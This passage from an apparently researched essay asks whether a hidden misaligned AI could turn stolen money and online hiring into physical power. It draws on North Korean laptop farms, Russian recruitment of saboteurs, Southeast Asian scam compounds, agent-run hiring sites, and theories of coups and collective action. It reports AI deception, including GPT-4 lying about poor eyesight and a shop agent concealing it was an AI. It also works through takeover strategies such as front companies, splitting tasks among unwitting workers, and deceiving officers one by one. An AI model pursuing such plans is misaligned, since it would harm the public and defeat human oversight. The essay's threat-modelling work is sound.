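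North Korea can also withstand being blamed, as Russia did after NotPetya. The FBI publicly named it for the Bybit theft within days, and it stole far more the following year. A hidden AI with the same coins would lack a state's protection, and it would have no port to ship goods to and no agents to frighten a dishonest launderer. It would also have to bargain with professional criminals, which could go badly if it were anything like the AI that ran an office shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). That AI had mostly stopped losing money, but it was still ready to sign a contract for onion futures, which American law has banned since 1958, until a member of staff stepped in.

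The AI could offer its skills to a government. A state under sanctions might provide computers, launderers and protection in exchange for billions in stolen money. This resembles the bargain with a dictator that Bengio and colleagues describe, and it may be the quickest way for an AI to turn theft into physical resources. But the government would control the electricity and the soldiers, so it would have power over the AI as well as being its ally.

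### When the owner looks like an ordinary firm

Ownership depends on a state that will enforce it. Police remove trespassers, registries record who owns what, and courts enforce contracts. If the state turns against an owner, the owner keeps only what it can hide or defend, and the benefit of anything it has already used. An AI that authorities had identified could still buy some things quickly and anonymously, such as computing time, stolen data or small jobs, and freezing its money afterwards wouldn't undo those purchases. Buildings and machines are easier to seize because they stay in place, so such an AI would gain much less control than its wealth suggests.

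However, a freeze or seizure requires somebody to notice a crime or a forbidden owner first. If the AI's money belonged to a firm that had real customers and paid its taxes, banks would instead protect the firm's accounts from thieves, and the police would protect its data centre from intruders. As in the scenario where an AI openly builds up a robotics business, employees would have no particular reason to be suspicious.

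Prince Group shows how far a firm can get this way. For about ten years it operated openly in Cambodia, with a bank and large property developments, and its chairman, Chen Zhi, advised the country's prime ministers. If the American charges are right, fraud paid for much of this. But the firm still depended on governments for protection. In January 2026, three months after the charges became public, Cambodian authorities arrested Chen and sent him to China.

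A front company would also take time to build and would need human directors, accountants and some way of making money. If it ran a 5% risk each year that an investigation would reveal who controlled it, it would have about a 60% chance of staying hidden for ten years. Ten firms would be safer than one only if exposing the first didn't expose the rest, and investigators could easily link them through shared directors or payments.

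An AI on Cotra's inside route could skip most of this. The company it worked for would already have the accounts, the legal name and the suppliers, so the AI would only have to influence what the company bought. An extra order for servers would look like normal business if the AI also wrote the forecast that justified it. The managers could still cancel the order, and a court could freeze the company's accounts if the truth came out. After that, the AI's control would depend on how many people were willing to keep working for it even though that was illegal.

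## Hiring people to act in the physical world

An AI might hire people who don't know what they are part of, so that it doesn't have to rely on people who are willing to break the law. Freelance websites let a customer describe a job, pick an applicant and pay online without meeting anyone. An AI could divide a project into pieces that each look harmless, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building, and give each piece to a different person.

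The idea of an AI hiring people became well known in 2023, when GPT-4, with some human help, got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. By 2026 AI agents had their own marketplace for hiring people.

### AI agents as employers

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let AI agents hire people, and by December it advertised more than 787,000 worker profiles. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 tasks publicly visible about two weeks after the launch. A third had been posted through software channels, which suggests automation but doesn't prove that an AI chose the task. The median pay was $25. One agent wrote "I need a body" and offered $90 for the design of a robot shell. Another requested delivery of an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time.

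Requesters easily found willing people, receiving tens of thousands of applications, but they had filled fewer than 3% of the places on offer. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page as a task required and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid. The reporter behind Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) also earned nothing. Wilkins, writing for Futurism, says one AI employer pestered that reporter with messages and then began writing to his work email.

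The workers often couldn't have known who they were working for. The site labelled 300 of the 303 requesters as human, including every one that had posted through software. Mehta and Deshkumar judged about a sixth of the tasks abusive, such as opening accounts in bulk or impersonating somebody in job interviews. Seven simple screening rules would have caught these with one false alarm, though a careful requester would be harder to catch. The chance of exposure on such a site therefore depends a good deal on whether its owners screen tasks.

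An AI that can't visit the site of a job also has to find out whether the job was done. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 779 tasks from a snapshot taken in May, nearly all on RentAHuman. Almost half required physical action, 37% asked for a photograph and 31% asked workers to prove who they were. Requesters had already cancelled more than half of the tasks. Asking for proof reduces the problem Putin had with his informants, but it takes up the worker's time and leaves a record of what the employer wanted.

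Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, is an example of an AI employing the same people for months. It interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. It didn't always mention that it was an AI, on the grounds that this would put good candidates off. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, it also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan and lost the staff rota the day after opening. People at Andon Labs had to help it with permits (SFist, 2026).

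In August, TIME reported Luna's first dismissal of a worker (Perrigo, 2026, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*). The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but forgotten it, and recommended the dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its rules. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the best models of December 2026, so this kind of forgetting may be temporary.

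### Who is guilty when the employer is a program

Under an old rule of English law, someone who arranges a crime through an unwitting person is guilty of it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) illustrates the rule with a man who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, although he hadn't handed the child the apple. It did not convict the wife, whom lawyers would call an innocent agent.

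If an AI arranged the act, tracing responsibility back leads to something the law treats as software. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to make money, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme with hired help. The user didn't intend a crime, and the developer may not have foreseen one. The hired workers are guilty only if they knew the essential facts, or perhaps if they deliberately avoided learning them. Krook considers five scenarios, each with four parties. He finds clear liability in only one of the 20 combinations, for a user who sets out to commit a crime with an AI's help. He finds no liability in nine, but five of those concern the AI itself, so the gap is narrower than it sounds. In most of the remaining ten, the answer depends on what a person knew or intended.

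Krook would hold users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent. He would also hold developers strictly liable for risks to society as a whole. He rejects punishing the AI because a user could start another copy. Who should be liable is also an open question in the United States. *Welcome to the Age of AI Crime and Punishment* (Fitzgerald, 2026) recommends a long Bloomberg Businessweek article about it.

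A misaligned AI would care about these rules mainly because of their effect on its workers. Keeping the workers ignorant protects them from conviction, which may make them less nervous about taking the job. But workers who have done nothing wrong also have no reason to keep quiet when the police call. Krook points out that if nobody can identify the user, the hired workers may be the only people investigators can find, so the investigation would probably begin with them.

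### Russia's online recruits

Russia has used this method on a large scale, with human organisers. European countries expelled many of its experienced agents after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia then turned to people it could recruit through Telegram and similar networks, according to EBU Spotlight. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), written with the think tank GLOBSEC, counts 151 incidents in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026, ranging from graffiti to arson and explosives.

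The researchers identified 172 alleged perpetrators, about 95% of them without formal ties to Russian intelligence. Nearly all wanted money. Recruits often began with minor tasks for very small sums. Those who travelled to another country for a job mostly received a few hundred euros. Committed supporters of the Kremlin took on more ambitious attacks and often got several thousand. Some recruits did not know they were working for Moscow, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

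The quality of the work varied. In September 2024 one network tried twice to burn the property of a Lithuanian company that supplies Ukraine. The second team had come from Spain and failed to set the equipment alight. In London, a group led by Dylan Earl burned down a warehouse holding supplies for Ukraine, but it acted before its Russian handler had approved the timing, and he complained that he now couldn't pay for it. A judge gave Earl 17 years in prison. Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* reports that European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded. It also reports that using go-betweens made the campaign cheaper but less competent and less secret.

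Investigators have mostly caught people at the bottom of these operations. Only one of the 151 cases involved operatives from the Russian security services, and nine more involved people with ties to them. Serbian police arrested 11 people in September 2025 over provocations in France and Germany, but the man accused of training them is still at large. Sky News' *How Russia is using 'disposable agents' from Ukraine to sabotage Europe* (2026) reports that two suspects escaped to Belarus after an explosion on a Polish railway line that November.

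These counts don't show how likely a recruit is to get caught, because they usually include a case only after investigators have connected it to Russia. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone and rarely found out who was behind them. Some of these attempts may have had nothing to do with Russia, but the share of recruits who are arrested could be much lower than the number of named suspects suggests.

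This is the best evidence that an organiser can get strangers to take serious risks from a distance, which the persuasion experiments couldn't test. It supports the pessimists, though many recruits weren't entirely strangers. Friends brought in friends, some Ukrainian refugees heard from people they had known before the war, and about 90% of the perpetrators worked with at least one other person. An AI could imitate an old acquaintance, but it would need to know a lot about both the acquaintance and the recruit.

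Russia can also benefit from failed attacks in a way that an AI seeking control mostly can't. Kinga Redlowska, quoted in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), says that even failed attacks achieve Russian aims by creating fear and draining security resources. An AI that needed a working building would gain nothing from a failed attempt to build one. Even Russia now seems to want better workers. According to Newswav, Poland's security service said in May 2026 that Russia was moving from one-time recruits to more professional operations that draw on organised crime.

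### North Korea's laptop hosts

North Korea's remote IT workers need much duller help, but they need it every day. They take jobs at American companies under stolen or invented identities and do the work from abroad. The companies send new employees a laptop and expect it to stay in the United States, so somebody there has to receive it and keep it running.

Christina Chapman kept laptops at her home in Arizona for North Korean remote workers for about three years from October 2020, after a stranger approached her on LinkedIn. The scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, placed workers at 309 companies and brought in more than $17 million. The FBI took more than 90 laptops from her house in October 2023. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison and ordered her to forfeit money meant for the North Koreans and pay a further $176,850, about 1% of what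 the scheme had earned. She had once asked her contacts to find someone else to complete federal employment forms because she knew she could go to prison for falsifying them.

The case is good evidence that an ordinary person will do illegal work for years for people she never meets. It also shows that a job that seems completely digital can still have a physical requirement. An AI could write the software and perhaps pass the video interview, but if the employer mails a laptop, the AI needs an address and someone there to receive it.

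Chapman was useful for so long because she was reliable, which also made losing her more damaging. When a company dismisses a fake employee, the North Koreans lose one salary, but the search of her house interrupted dozens of jobs and gave the FBI machines that led back to the employers. In June 2025 American authorities announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms across 16 states. North Korea could find new hosts, but companies and investigators now knew what to look for.

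### Replacing recruits and leaving evidence

In the retry formula given at the start, only a failed attempt can expose the plan. Sabotage doesn't fit this well, because a successful fire also brings detectives. Let s be the chance that a success leads investigators to the organiser and ends the plan. The chance of getting through one step then becomes

p(1 − s) / (p + (1 − p)d)

Suppose a plan needs 20 successful jobs, recruits succeed half the time, and failed jobs are retried. If every attempt, successful or not, has a 1% chance of ending the plan, the plan has a 67% chance of finishing. If the risk is 5% per attempt, that chance falls to 14%, or to 38% if only failed attempts carry the risk. These numbers are invented, but they show how a plan can still fail even when each recruit can be replaced for a few hundred euros.

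For Russia, both d and s are close to zero, because the state protects the organisers and no arrest in Warsaw or London ends the campaign. A hidden AI is protected in a different way, because it has no face for a recruit to describe and no flat for police to find, and the recruit may sincerely believe that the employer was human. But the recruit's phone holds messages and payment details, which may lead to an account, a server or another recruit. The perpetrators in the Lithuanian case were connected to a wider network of Colombians linked to sabotage in several other countries. If an AI reused its accounts or methods, its jobs would be connected in the same way, and an arrest over one could end many others.

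Arrests also change p. Long prison sentences make the next person more hesitant, and website owners who have read about a case may start screening for similar requests. The AI could offer more money, but an unusually large payment for a simple errand gives people a reason to ask questions.

### Errands and skilled work

Strangers can evidently deliver things, take photographs, put up posters and look after laptops. These jobs need little training, and the employer can check most of them remotely. If a job fails, the employer usually loses only the fee and some time.

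Jobs that depend on several strangers at once are much harder. If a task needs five people on the same afternoon and each has an 80% chance of turning up and doing the work properly, all five will do so only 33% of the time. Hiring a backup for each person raises this to 82% if their failures are independent, but it also means ten people know something about the job.

The more skill and judgement a job requires, the more the employer has to explain. A courier doesn't need to know what is in the parcel, but an electrician repairing a faulty cooling system needs to know what it cools, how much power it draws and what happens if it stops. Maintenance also requires the same people to come back, with keys and spare parts, and to notice problems the instructions don't mention. An AI could guide a novice through an earpiece, as Lee imagined, but the novice would still learn a good deal about the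 place by working there.

Companies deal with this by training people, giving them stable jobs and letting them talk to one another. An AI behind an ordinary firm could do the same, but its employees would know where the building was, what was in it and whose name was on their contracts. The AI would therefore lose much of the secrecy that splitting the work among strangers was meant to provide.

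## What industrial online fraud needs on the ground

Online fraud in Southeast Asia developed in guarded scam compounds, many of whose workers are trafficked, even though most of the work is typing and victims usually encounter it only on a screen. Governments have spent two years raiding these compounds and cutting off their supplies, which makes the industry a useful test of how much a digital business depends on physical things.

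### The size of the industry

The UN Human Rights Office estimates that at least 300,000 people work in scam operations across Southeast Asia, though not all of them against their will. The office cites worldwide revenue of about $64 billion a year, according to Mishra's *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (2026). More than $43.8 billion of this comes from the Mekong region, which has 74% of the compounds. The worldwide figure may be out of date, because the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China’s Exploitation of Scam Centers in Southeast Asia* (2025) gives an almost identical estimate, $63.9 billion, for 2023.

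Victims' losses are a different measure, because they include money taken by scammers who don't work in compounds. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime puts losses for 2025 at between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion. The Straits Times' *Scam losses soar in Asia* (2026) compares this with $18 billion to $38 billion in 2023. The increase is probably real, but the 2025 figure covers Australia and New Zealand as well as East and Southeast Asia. The UN's 2023 estimate covered only East and Southeast Asia, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

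Myanmar has around 30 scam compounds along its border with Thailand, including KK Park and Shwe Kokko. Cambodia's are in the port of Sihanoukville, in border towns such as Bavet and Poipet, and increasingly in the countryside. Laos is the third main centre. UNOG Newsroom's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in Southeast Asia* reports a 2023 UN estimate that about 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia might be forced to do this work, with at least tens of thousands more involved in Laos, Thailand and the Philippines. DW reports that the Cambodian government has since said more than 210,000 suspected foreign scammers left the country voluntarily, so either the industry had grown a great deal since 2023 or the government overcounted.

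### Why the work needed buildings

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of how the work is organised. It draws on interviews with 145 insiders, including trafficking survivors, compound managers and money launderers. Its subject is romance-baiting, in which a scammer spends weeks or months becoming a victim's friend or partner and then steers the victim towards a fake investment site. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust. Senior staff handled the rest, including taking the money at the end.

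The other inputs were cheap. A stolen or invented identity for a social media account cost $70 to $100, and a copy of a fake investment site cost a little over $200. The main expense was talking to victims, because each one needed attention every day. Scripts let managers use people with no experience, but a few hundred workers still needed desks, beds and meals.

Many of these workers would have left if they could, so their employers also needed walls and guards. Survivors told the UN that managers took their passports and made them work up to 19 hours a day. One man from Thailand had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to another compound. An AI hiring strangers online would also face the problem of keeping workers from leaving or talking, which these managers handled with violence.

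In *Divided Lands*, Fauveaud and Kemp (2026) describe fieldwork in seven Cambodian provinces, where fraud operators favoured smaller cities that had good roads and reliable electricity but attracted less notice than the capital. They often took over existing buildings, such as border casinos and coastal resorts that had lost their tourists during the pandemic. Casinos also suited them because large amounts of cash and many foreign visitors already passed through.

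A site with hundreds of workers is hard to hide, so operators found protectors. Most compounds on Myanmar's border operate under the Karen Border Guard Force, a militia affiliated with the Myanmar military. In Bavet, Cambodia, a scam worker told Fauveaud and Kemp that owners usually ate with provincial leaders, and that police raided only small places "with no tycoons to protect them". He is one witness, but other survivors described police entering compounds to collect payments. Deccan Chronicle's *Cambodia Shuts Over 700 Cyberscam Locations* (2026) reports that the government's list of arrests included 15 senior officials and law enforcement officers.

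Moving the proceeds takes much less space. Operators send them through other people's bank accounts and thousands of cryptocurrency wallets, often using launderers who advertise on messaging apps. Governments can freeze some of this money on the way, but closing a compound doesn't stop its launderers from working.

### What happened when governments cut the supplies

Early in 2025 Thailand blocked internet connections across its border with Myanmar, and a wider crackdown sent about 7,000 workers home. Scam compounds responded by installing many receivers for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, according to eNCA's *SpaceX says 'disabled' 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centres*. Thailand had also cut off electricity at times. *Myanmar has declared a 'zero tolerance' policy for cyberscams* (Kinetz, 2025) reports that solar panels had appeared at some sites, though it isn't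 clear how much power they supplied. Satellite images showed that 14 of 21 known compounds around the town of Myawaddy had built or expanded during the year.

On 19 October 2025 Myanmar's army raided KK Park and removed 30 Starlink terminals. Myanmar Witness' *Reported explosions, shutdowns and the raid at KK Park* concludes from photographs and satellite images that the compound probably had hundreds. Three days after the raid, SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals across Myanmar, but at least two compounds stayed online. A worker at one of them told Kinetz that three of his company's four units had stopped, and the company carried on with the fourth.

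The army then began blowing up and bulldozing KK Park. By mid-December the government said it had demolished 413 of the compound's 635 buildings. Independent analysts who studied images of the first wave of demolition found 31 buildings flattened and at least 78 partly damaged. Most of the compound still appeared wholly or partly intact on 4 December, but its streets were empty.

Only about 1,500 of its workers, out of an estimated tens of thousands, had left through official channels in Thailand. Even if the workforce was only 20,000, that is less than 8%. Nobody knows where all the others went, but more than 200 African workers moved to a nearby compound called Apollo. Another company moved dozens of staff, with their computers and Wi-Fi equipment, to a third site to quickly resume selling a fake gold investment to older American men.

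Cambodia's crackdown was much larger. Between July 2025 and October 2026 the authorities raided 972 locations, deported 23,760 foreigners and put 5,032 suspects in pre-trial detention, according to Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026). They also revoked 18 casino licences. In late August the government claimed that no compounds remained.

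That may be close to the truth for big compounds, but it doesn't mean the fraud has stopped. In May 2026, Fauveaud and Kemp's team saw small groups working at night in emptied buildings in Poipet, with no lights visible from outside. Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026) quotes an analyst at the UN drugs and crime office who said of the raided centres that "none of the operations stopped". He said they had moved to villas and other properties, where police would have more trouble catching them.

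Some scam groups left Cambodia. Le (2026), in *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread*, describes one that rented a hotel in northern Vietnam in June and operated there with equipment and data from Cambodia. It avoided hiring Vietnamese staff or targeting Vietnamese victims. Police charged 89 people in October. Sri Lankan police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners for suspected cybercrime in the first months of 2026. A Vietnamese investigator told Le that someone could start a 15-person operation for less than $4,000 by buying second-hand phones and using Telegram to buy scripts, stolen data and money-laundering services.

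The moves seem to have cost the operators money. Vietnamese police think the hotel group took nearly $2 million, or about $22,000 for each person charged. At that rate, a full year might bring in about $60,000 per person, while the UN's estimates for the Mekong imply roughly $146,000 per worker. The comparison is crude, because police may have missed some victims and a new operation takes time to find its first ones. Thousands of former workers were also stranded in Cambodia without money or papers, so a lot of work must have stopped, at least for a while.

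Nobody has measured how much fraud the raids prevented. Lucente (2026), in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, a publication of the UN's crime research institute, calls the dominant pattern in the first half of the year "displacement rather than disruption". Loss figures for 2026 will be a better test than counts of raided buildings. For now it looks as though governments closed many of the large sites, while most managers kept their skills and contacts and looked for somewhere else to work.

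### AI and the people who do the typing

AI can do much of the conversation. From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about this, and all said that people in their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and copied the reply, or had the model translate a draft and give it the tone of, for example, an upper-class professional. They also used face-swapping during short video calls meant to prove they were real.

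Software companies sell tools for industrial online fraud. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) examined two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. One translated messages in more than 100 languages and included a role-playing chatbot that could help a poorly educated worker pose as an expert. The other included a program that took screenshots of employees' computers and used AI to report on their behaviour. In that case, AI helped managers supervise workers rather than replace them.

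None of the insiders described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. In 2024 and 2025, some operations were testing whether AI could help one worker handle more victims at once, but insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to the models. Models have since become more capable, and raids have made a large captive workforce harder to keep, so trafficked labour may no longer be cheaper.

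Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could build trust alone. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. They trusted the AI more, and 46% of them (about ten people) installed a harmless app it recommended, compared with 18% (about four people) for the human partner. The sample was small, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. Still, an AI based on models from 2024 and early 2025 kept up a false identity for a week, which is the skill most of the workforce was there to provide.

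Employers still want real people on camera. In late October 2026 a Telegram advertisement offered $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a modelling job in Pakistan with 12-hour night shifts, and the same recruiter was looking for a "real model" in Vietnam. A Cambodian analyst who has read thousands of these advertisements told Le that they usually seek women for video calls in romance scams. Faked video evidently hasn't replaced all of these workers, even though scammers have used it routinely for at least a year.

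It is unclear whether AI has reduced the industry's headcount. Lucente notes that there is no systematic evidence of how widely criminals use AI tools or how much the tools help. The number of scam workers in Cambodia has probably fallen sharply, but the police are a more likely cause than AI. The advertisements have continued, and more of the applicants now seem to be volunteers, including experienced managers who post their CVs.

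### What would remain if AI did the talking

If AI took over all the work of finding victims and winning their trust in the division of 300 people, about 39 people would be left. They would fit in a few villas, and most of them would presumably be there by choice, so the employer would no longer need dormitories, guards or a wall. It would also have less need of a friendly militia, because a small group can hide from the police instead of paying them. This supports the pessimists' case, since much of what the compounds needed on the ground came from using people to write messages.

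The remaining staff extract the money, launder it and maintain the fake investment sites. Insiders said this work was too important to delegate to AI, since one mistake could waste weeks of preparation. Criminals don't yet trust AI with this work, but it may well be able to do some of it, such as calming a suspicious victim. However well the AI does its part, getting the money out still requires somebody else to lend a bank account or accept the stolen coins.

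Unlike these criminals, a misaligned AI on rented servers would need no food, passports or bedrooms, and it couldn't go to prison. If it had access to other servers, it could copy itself to them faster than a fraud boss can move his staff across a border. But the boss can start again with second-hand phones in any flat that has electricity and an internet connection. A capable AI needs much scarcer computers, and the company that rents them out can close its account.

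The criminals also have a more modest aim, mainly income and safety, but they turned some of their money into local influence. A man living near Prum, on the Thai border, told Fauveaud and Kemp that about 70% of his village worked in the town, in casinos, in online jobs or as guards. A young woman elsewhere said the industry was paying for her to go to university. People who depend on a business may be reluctant to report it, and this is probably the closest existing example of digital income buying influence over places.

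However, the fraud bosses gained that hold under the protection of powerful businessmen in Cambodia's border regions, who had already grown rich on smuggling and then on casinos. The arrangement lasted until the United States and China put enough pressure on the government. During its border conflict with Cambodia, Thailand also bombed several Cambodian casino complexes that it called scam centres, according to CSIS's *From Fraud to the Frontlines*. Someone who only wants an income can move the business after losing a building, but an AI that had used its money to get control of a particular place would lose much more.

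## Power as other people's cooperation, and whether an AI could become its hub

Cambodia's fraud bosses had money, buildings and guards, but they lost many of their big compounds once the government turned against them. The government also depends on other people, since a prime minister cannot personally collect taxes or raid a casino. If power consists mostly of other people's cooperation, an AI might gain a lot of power without owning much. It would have to become a hub, with so much communication, payment or planning passing through it that others could not act together without it.

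### Why people obey rulers

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, Étienne de la Boétie, a French student in the 1550s, asked why whole nations put up with a tyrant who has only the power they give him. He thought a chain of people who profit from the tyranny kept the tyrant in power, rather than his guards, since Roman guards had killed more emperors than they had saved. Five or six people have direct access to the tyrant, six hundred profit under them, and those six hundred give provinces and financial posts to six thousand more. In all, perhaps millions of people have some stake in the tyranny.

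The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that under every government the governed have the greater force, so "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". By opinion he meant people's beliefs that the government is useful, that its rulers have a right to rule, and that owners have a right to their property. Fear and the hope of reward help a ruler only after such beliefs exist, since a man whom nobody else obeys can't do much harm or pay many people.

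Hannah Arendt's *On Violence* (1969) distinguishes power from violence. She defines power as the ability of people to act together, which lasts only as long as the group does. Violence relies on implements such as guns, so a few people can use it against many. Governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, but this helps them only while their soldiers obey. She notes that during the Hungarian revolution the weapons changed hands within hours.

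In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), Gene Sharp listed what rulers need from others: authority, helpers, skills, habits of obedience, material resources and the means to punish. All of these depend on people's cooperation, which rulers mostly get through institutions. Activists who use Sharp's ideas often call institutions such as the police and the civil service a ruler's "pillars of support", and try to win them over or persuade them to stop helping.

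By these standards, an AI with a billion dollars in stolen coins would have very little power. It could pay people, but it would have no group acting together on its behalf.

### Force has to obey too

The usual objection is that a small organised force can compel a large majority. A few hundred armed men can hold a town of 50,000 if no resident wants to be the first to resist. Sharp accepts much of this, because a united minority can deal one by one with people who have no organisation of their own. Arendt says violence can always destroy power. She thinks Gandhi's campaign would have ended in massacre and submission if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British.

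Hume argued that armed men must also be willing to obey. A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, he wrote, but had to lead his own soldiers by their opinion. This seems right, but it helps the majority less than it appears to, because someone who wants to rule may need the willing support of only a few units near the capital, which can then frighten everyone else. Arendt allowed for one exception, robot soldiers, which might let a single person destroy anybody he liked without support. Until such machines are available in large numbers, a would-be ruler still has to find people willing to use the weapons.

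In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, Brian Martin (1989) thinks that dividing society into a ruler and his subjects leaves out too much. Nearly everyone in a bureaucracy has both superiors and subordinates, and its procedures constrain even the people at the top. Factory workers could in theory walk out and start production somewhere else, but the police would probably remove them from the new site, and their old employer would hire replacements. Technology also matters, because a community that can feed and house itself can more easily refuse orders that a more dependent community has to accept. An AI might therefore gain power over people who needed the systems it ran, even if they had never thought of it as a ruler.

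### One person out of a hundred

People often obey governments they dislike because they expect everyone else to obey. A clerk who refuses an illegal order alone will probably lose his job, but if the whole ministry refuses, nobody can carry out the order. This makes obedience a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. Hume saw part of this when he wrote that a tyrant's reach depends on our own opinion or "the presumed opinion of others".

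Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows how fragile the result can be. It gives each person a threshold, the number of other people who must act before that person will. In its example, 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

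If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by round t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than x. Then

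r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. The abrupt change doesn't depend on the artificial row of thresholds from 0 to 99. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and their spread slowly increases, the number of rioters creeps up to about six. When the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100.

Who happens to turn up has a similar effect. Suppose a city's residents have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 form at random. About half of these crowds will produce at most one rioter, because nobody is willing to go first or nobody is willing to go second.

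Even a purely social plan can therefore fail because of one small fact that nobody knows. Suppose an AI has talked to everyone in the square and estimated every threshold, but each estimate has a 1% chance of being one too low. It would expect all 100 people to riot and would be wrong about 63% of the time. It would also need to know who listens to whom. In another of Granovetter's examples, a man will riot once half the crowd has joined, and 48 of the 100 people have. If he counts everyone equally, he stays out. But if 15 of his 20 friends are among the rioters, and he gives friends twice the weight of strangers, the weighted count is 63 out of 120, so he joins.

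A later study, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020), found that large crowds may be easier to predict than this suggests. It simulated crowds of 100 at the point where Granovetter's bell-curve model is most sensitive. When people always followed their thresholds, almost everyone joined in about a quarter of the crowds, and the rest failed. When people departed from their thresholds about 3% of the time, practically everyone in every crowd joined within about 25 rounds, because sooner or later somebody acted before their threshold was met and got the crowd past a gap in the thresholds.

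Groups of ten remained very unpredictable, so a plotter who depends on ten generals could not reliably predict what they would do. The randomness also allowed some crowds to start moving even though they had too few natural instigators. An AI that had removed every known troublemaker could still face a revolt started by someone acting out of character.

### How coups succeed

Coups are a good example of this problem, because officers who choose the losing side may go to prison or die. Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, examined 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, he thinks plotters succeed by convincing the armed forces that almost everyone already supports them and that any resistance will be minor. Singh calls this "making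 a fact", Australian Outlook reports. He argues that coups differ from battles, which the stronger side wins, and from elections, which the more popular side wins.

Singh's theory explains why plotters hurry to the radio station. It also explains why coups usually kill few people, since officers don't want to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause. High rank and plenty of weapons may not be enough for a coup to succeed. The senior Soviet officers all supported the coup of August 1991, but it failed. Hugo Chávez's attempt in Venezuela also failed. It had widespread support, but the plotters sent out a garbled message.

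Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, thinks Singh puts too much weight on controlling information. In 2016 Turkish soldiers took over the state broadcaster and CNN Turk, and their coup still failed. President Erdoğan had meanwhile appeared on live television by video call and asked people to go out into the streets. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the messages until loyal middle-ranking officers arrested them. Rabinowitz also suspects that the plotters' message may be unconvincing because the government is popular.

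Much of this work suits an AI. It could call 200 officers in the same minute, in voices they knew, and tell each of them that the others had already agreed. But an officer who gets a private call, unlike one who hears a radio broadcast, doesn't know that the others have heard the same message. He has to guess what they have heard, and he will probably ring one of them.

Suppose an AI separately tells each of 20 officers that the other 19 have joined. Those officers form 190 pairs who could compare notes. If each pair independently has a 1% chance of doing so during the critical hours, there is an 85% chance that at least one pair will. The AI could jam the phones or imitate the colleague who answers, but then it would have to deceive people who know each other well, all at once and without rehearsal.

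### What an AI could do from the centre

An AI that people already relied on would be in a better position than a stranger on the phone. La Boétie wrote that the tyrant's five or six favourites managed him so well that he took the blame for their misdeeds as well as his own. Copies of an AI could do the work of all the favourites and much of what the six hundred below them did. They could draft orders, summarise reports, decide which payments to make first, and tell each office what the others were doing.

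The AI could also advise rivals. A minister, an opposition leader and a general might each ask it what the other two were likely to do. In a coordination problem, a trusted forecast can come true because people act on what they expect of one another. To get 100 officials to accept an illegal order, an AI would only have to convince each of them that nobody else would refuse, not that the order was right. The persuasion experiments measured changes in people's own views, so they don't show how well an AI could do this.

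Institutions have started giving AI some of their work. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. The following month, Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and put it in charge of public tenders, at least in name. The US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that summer.

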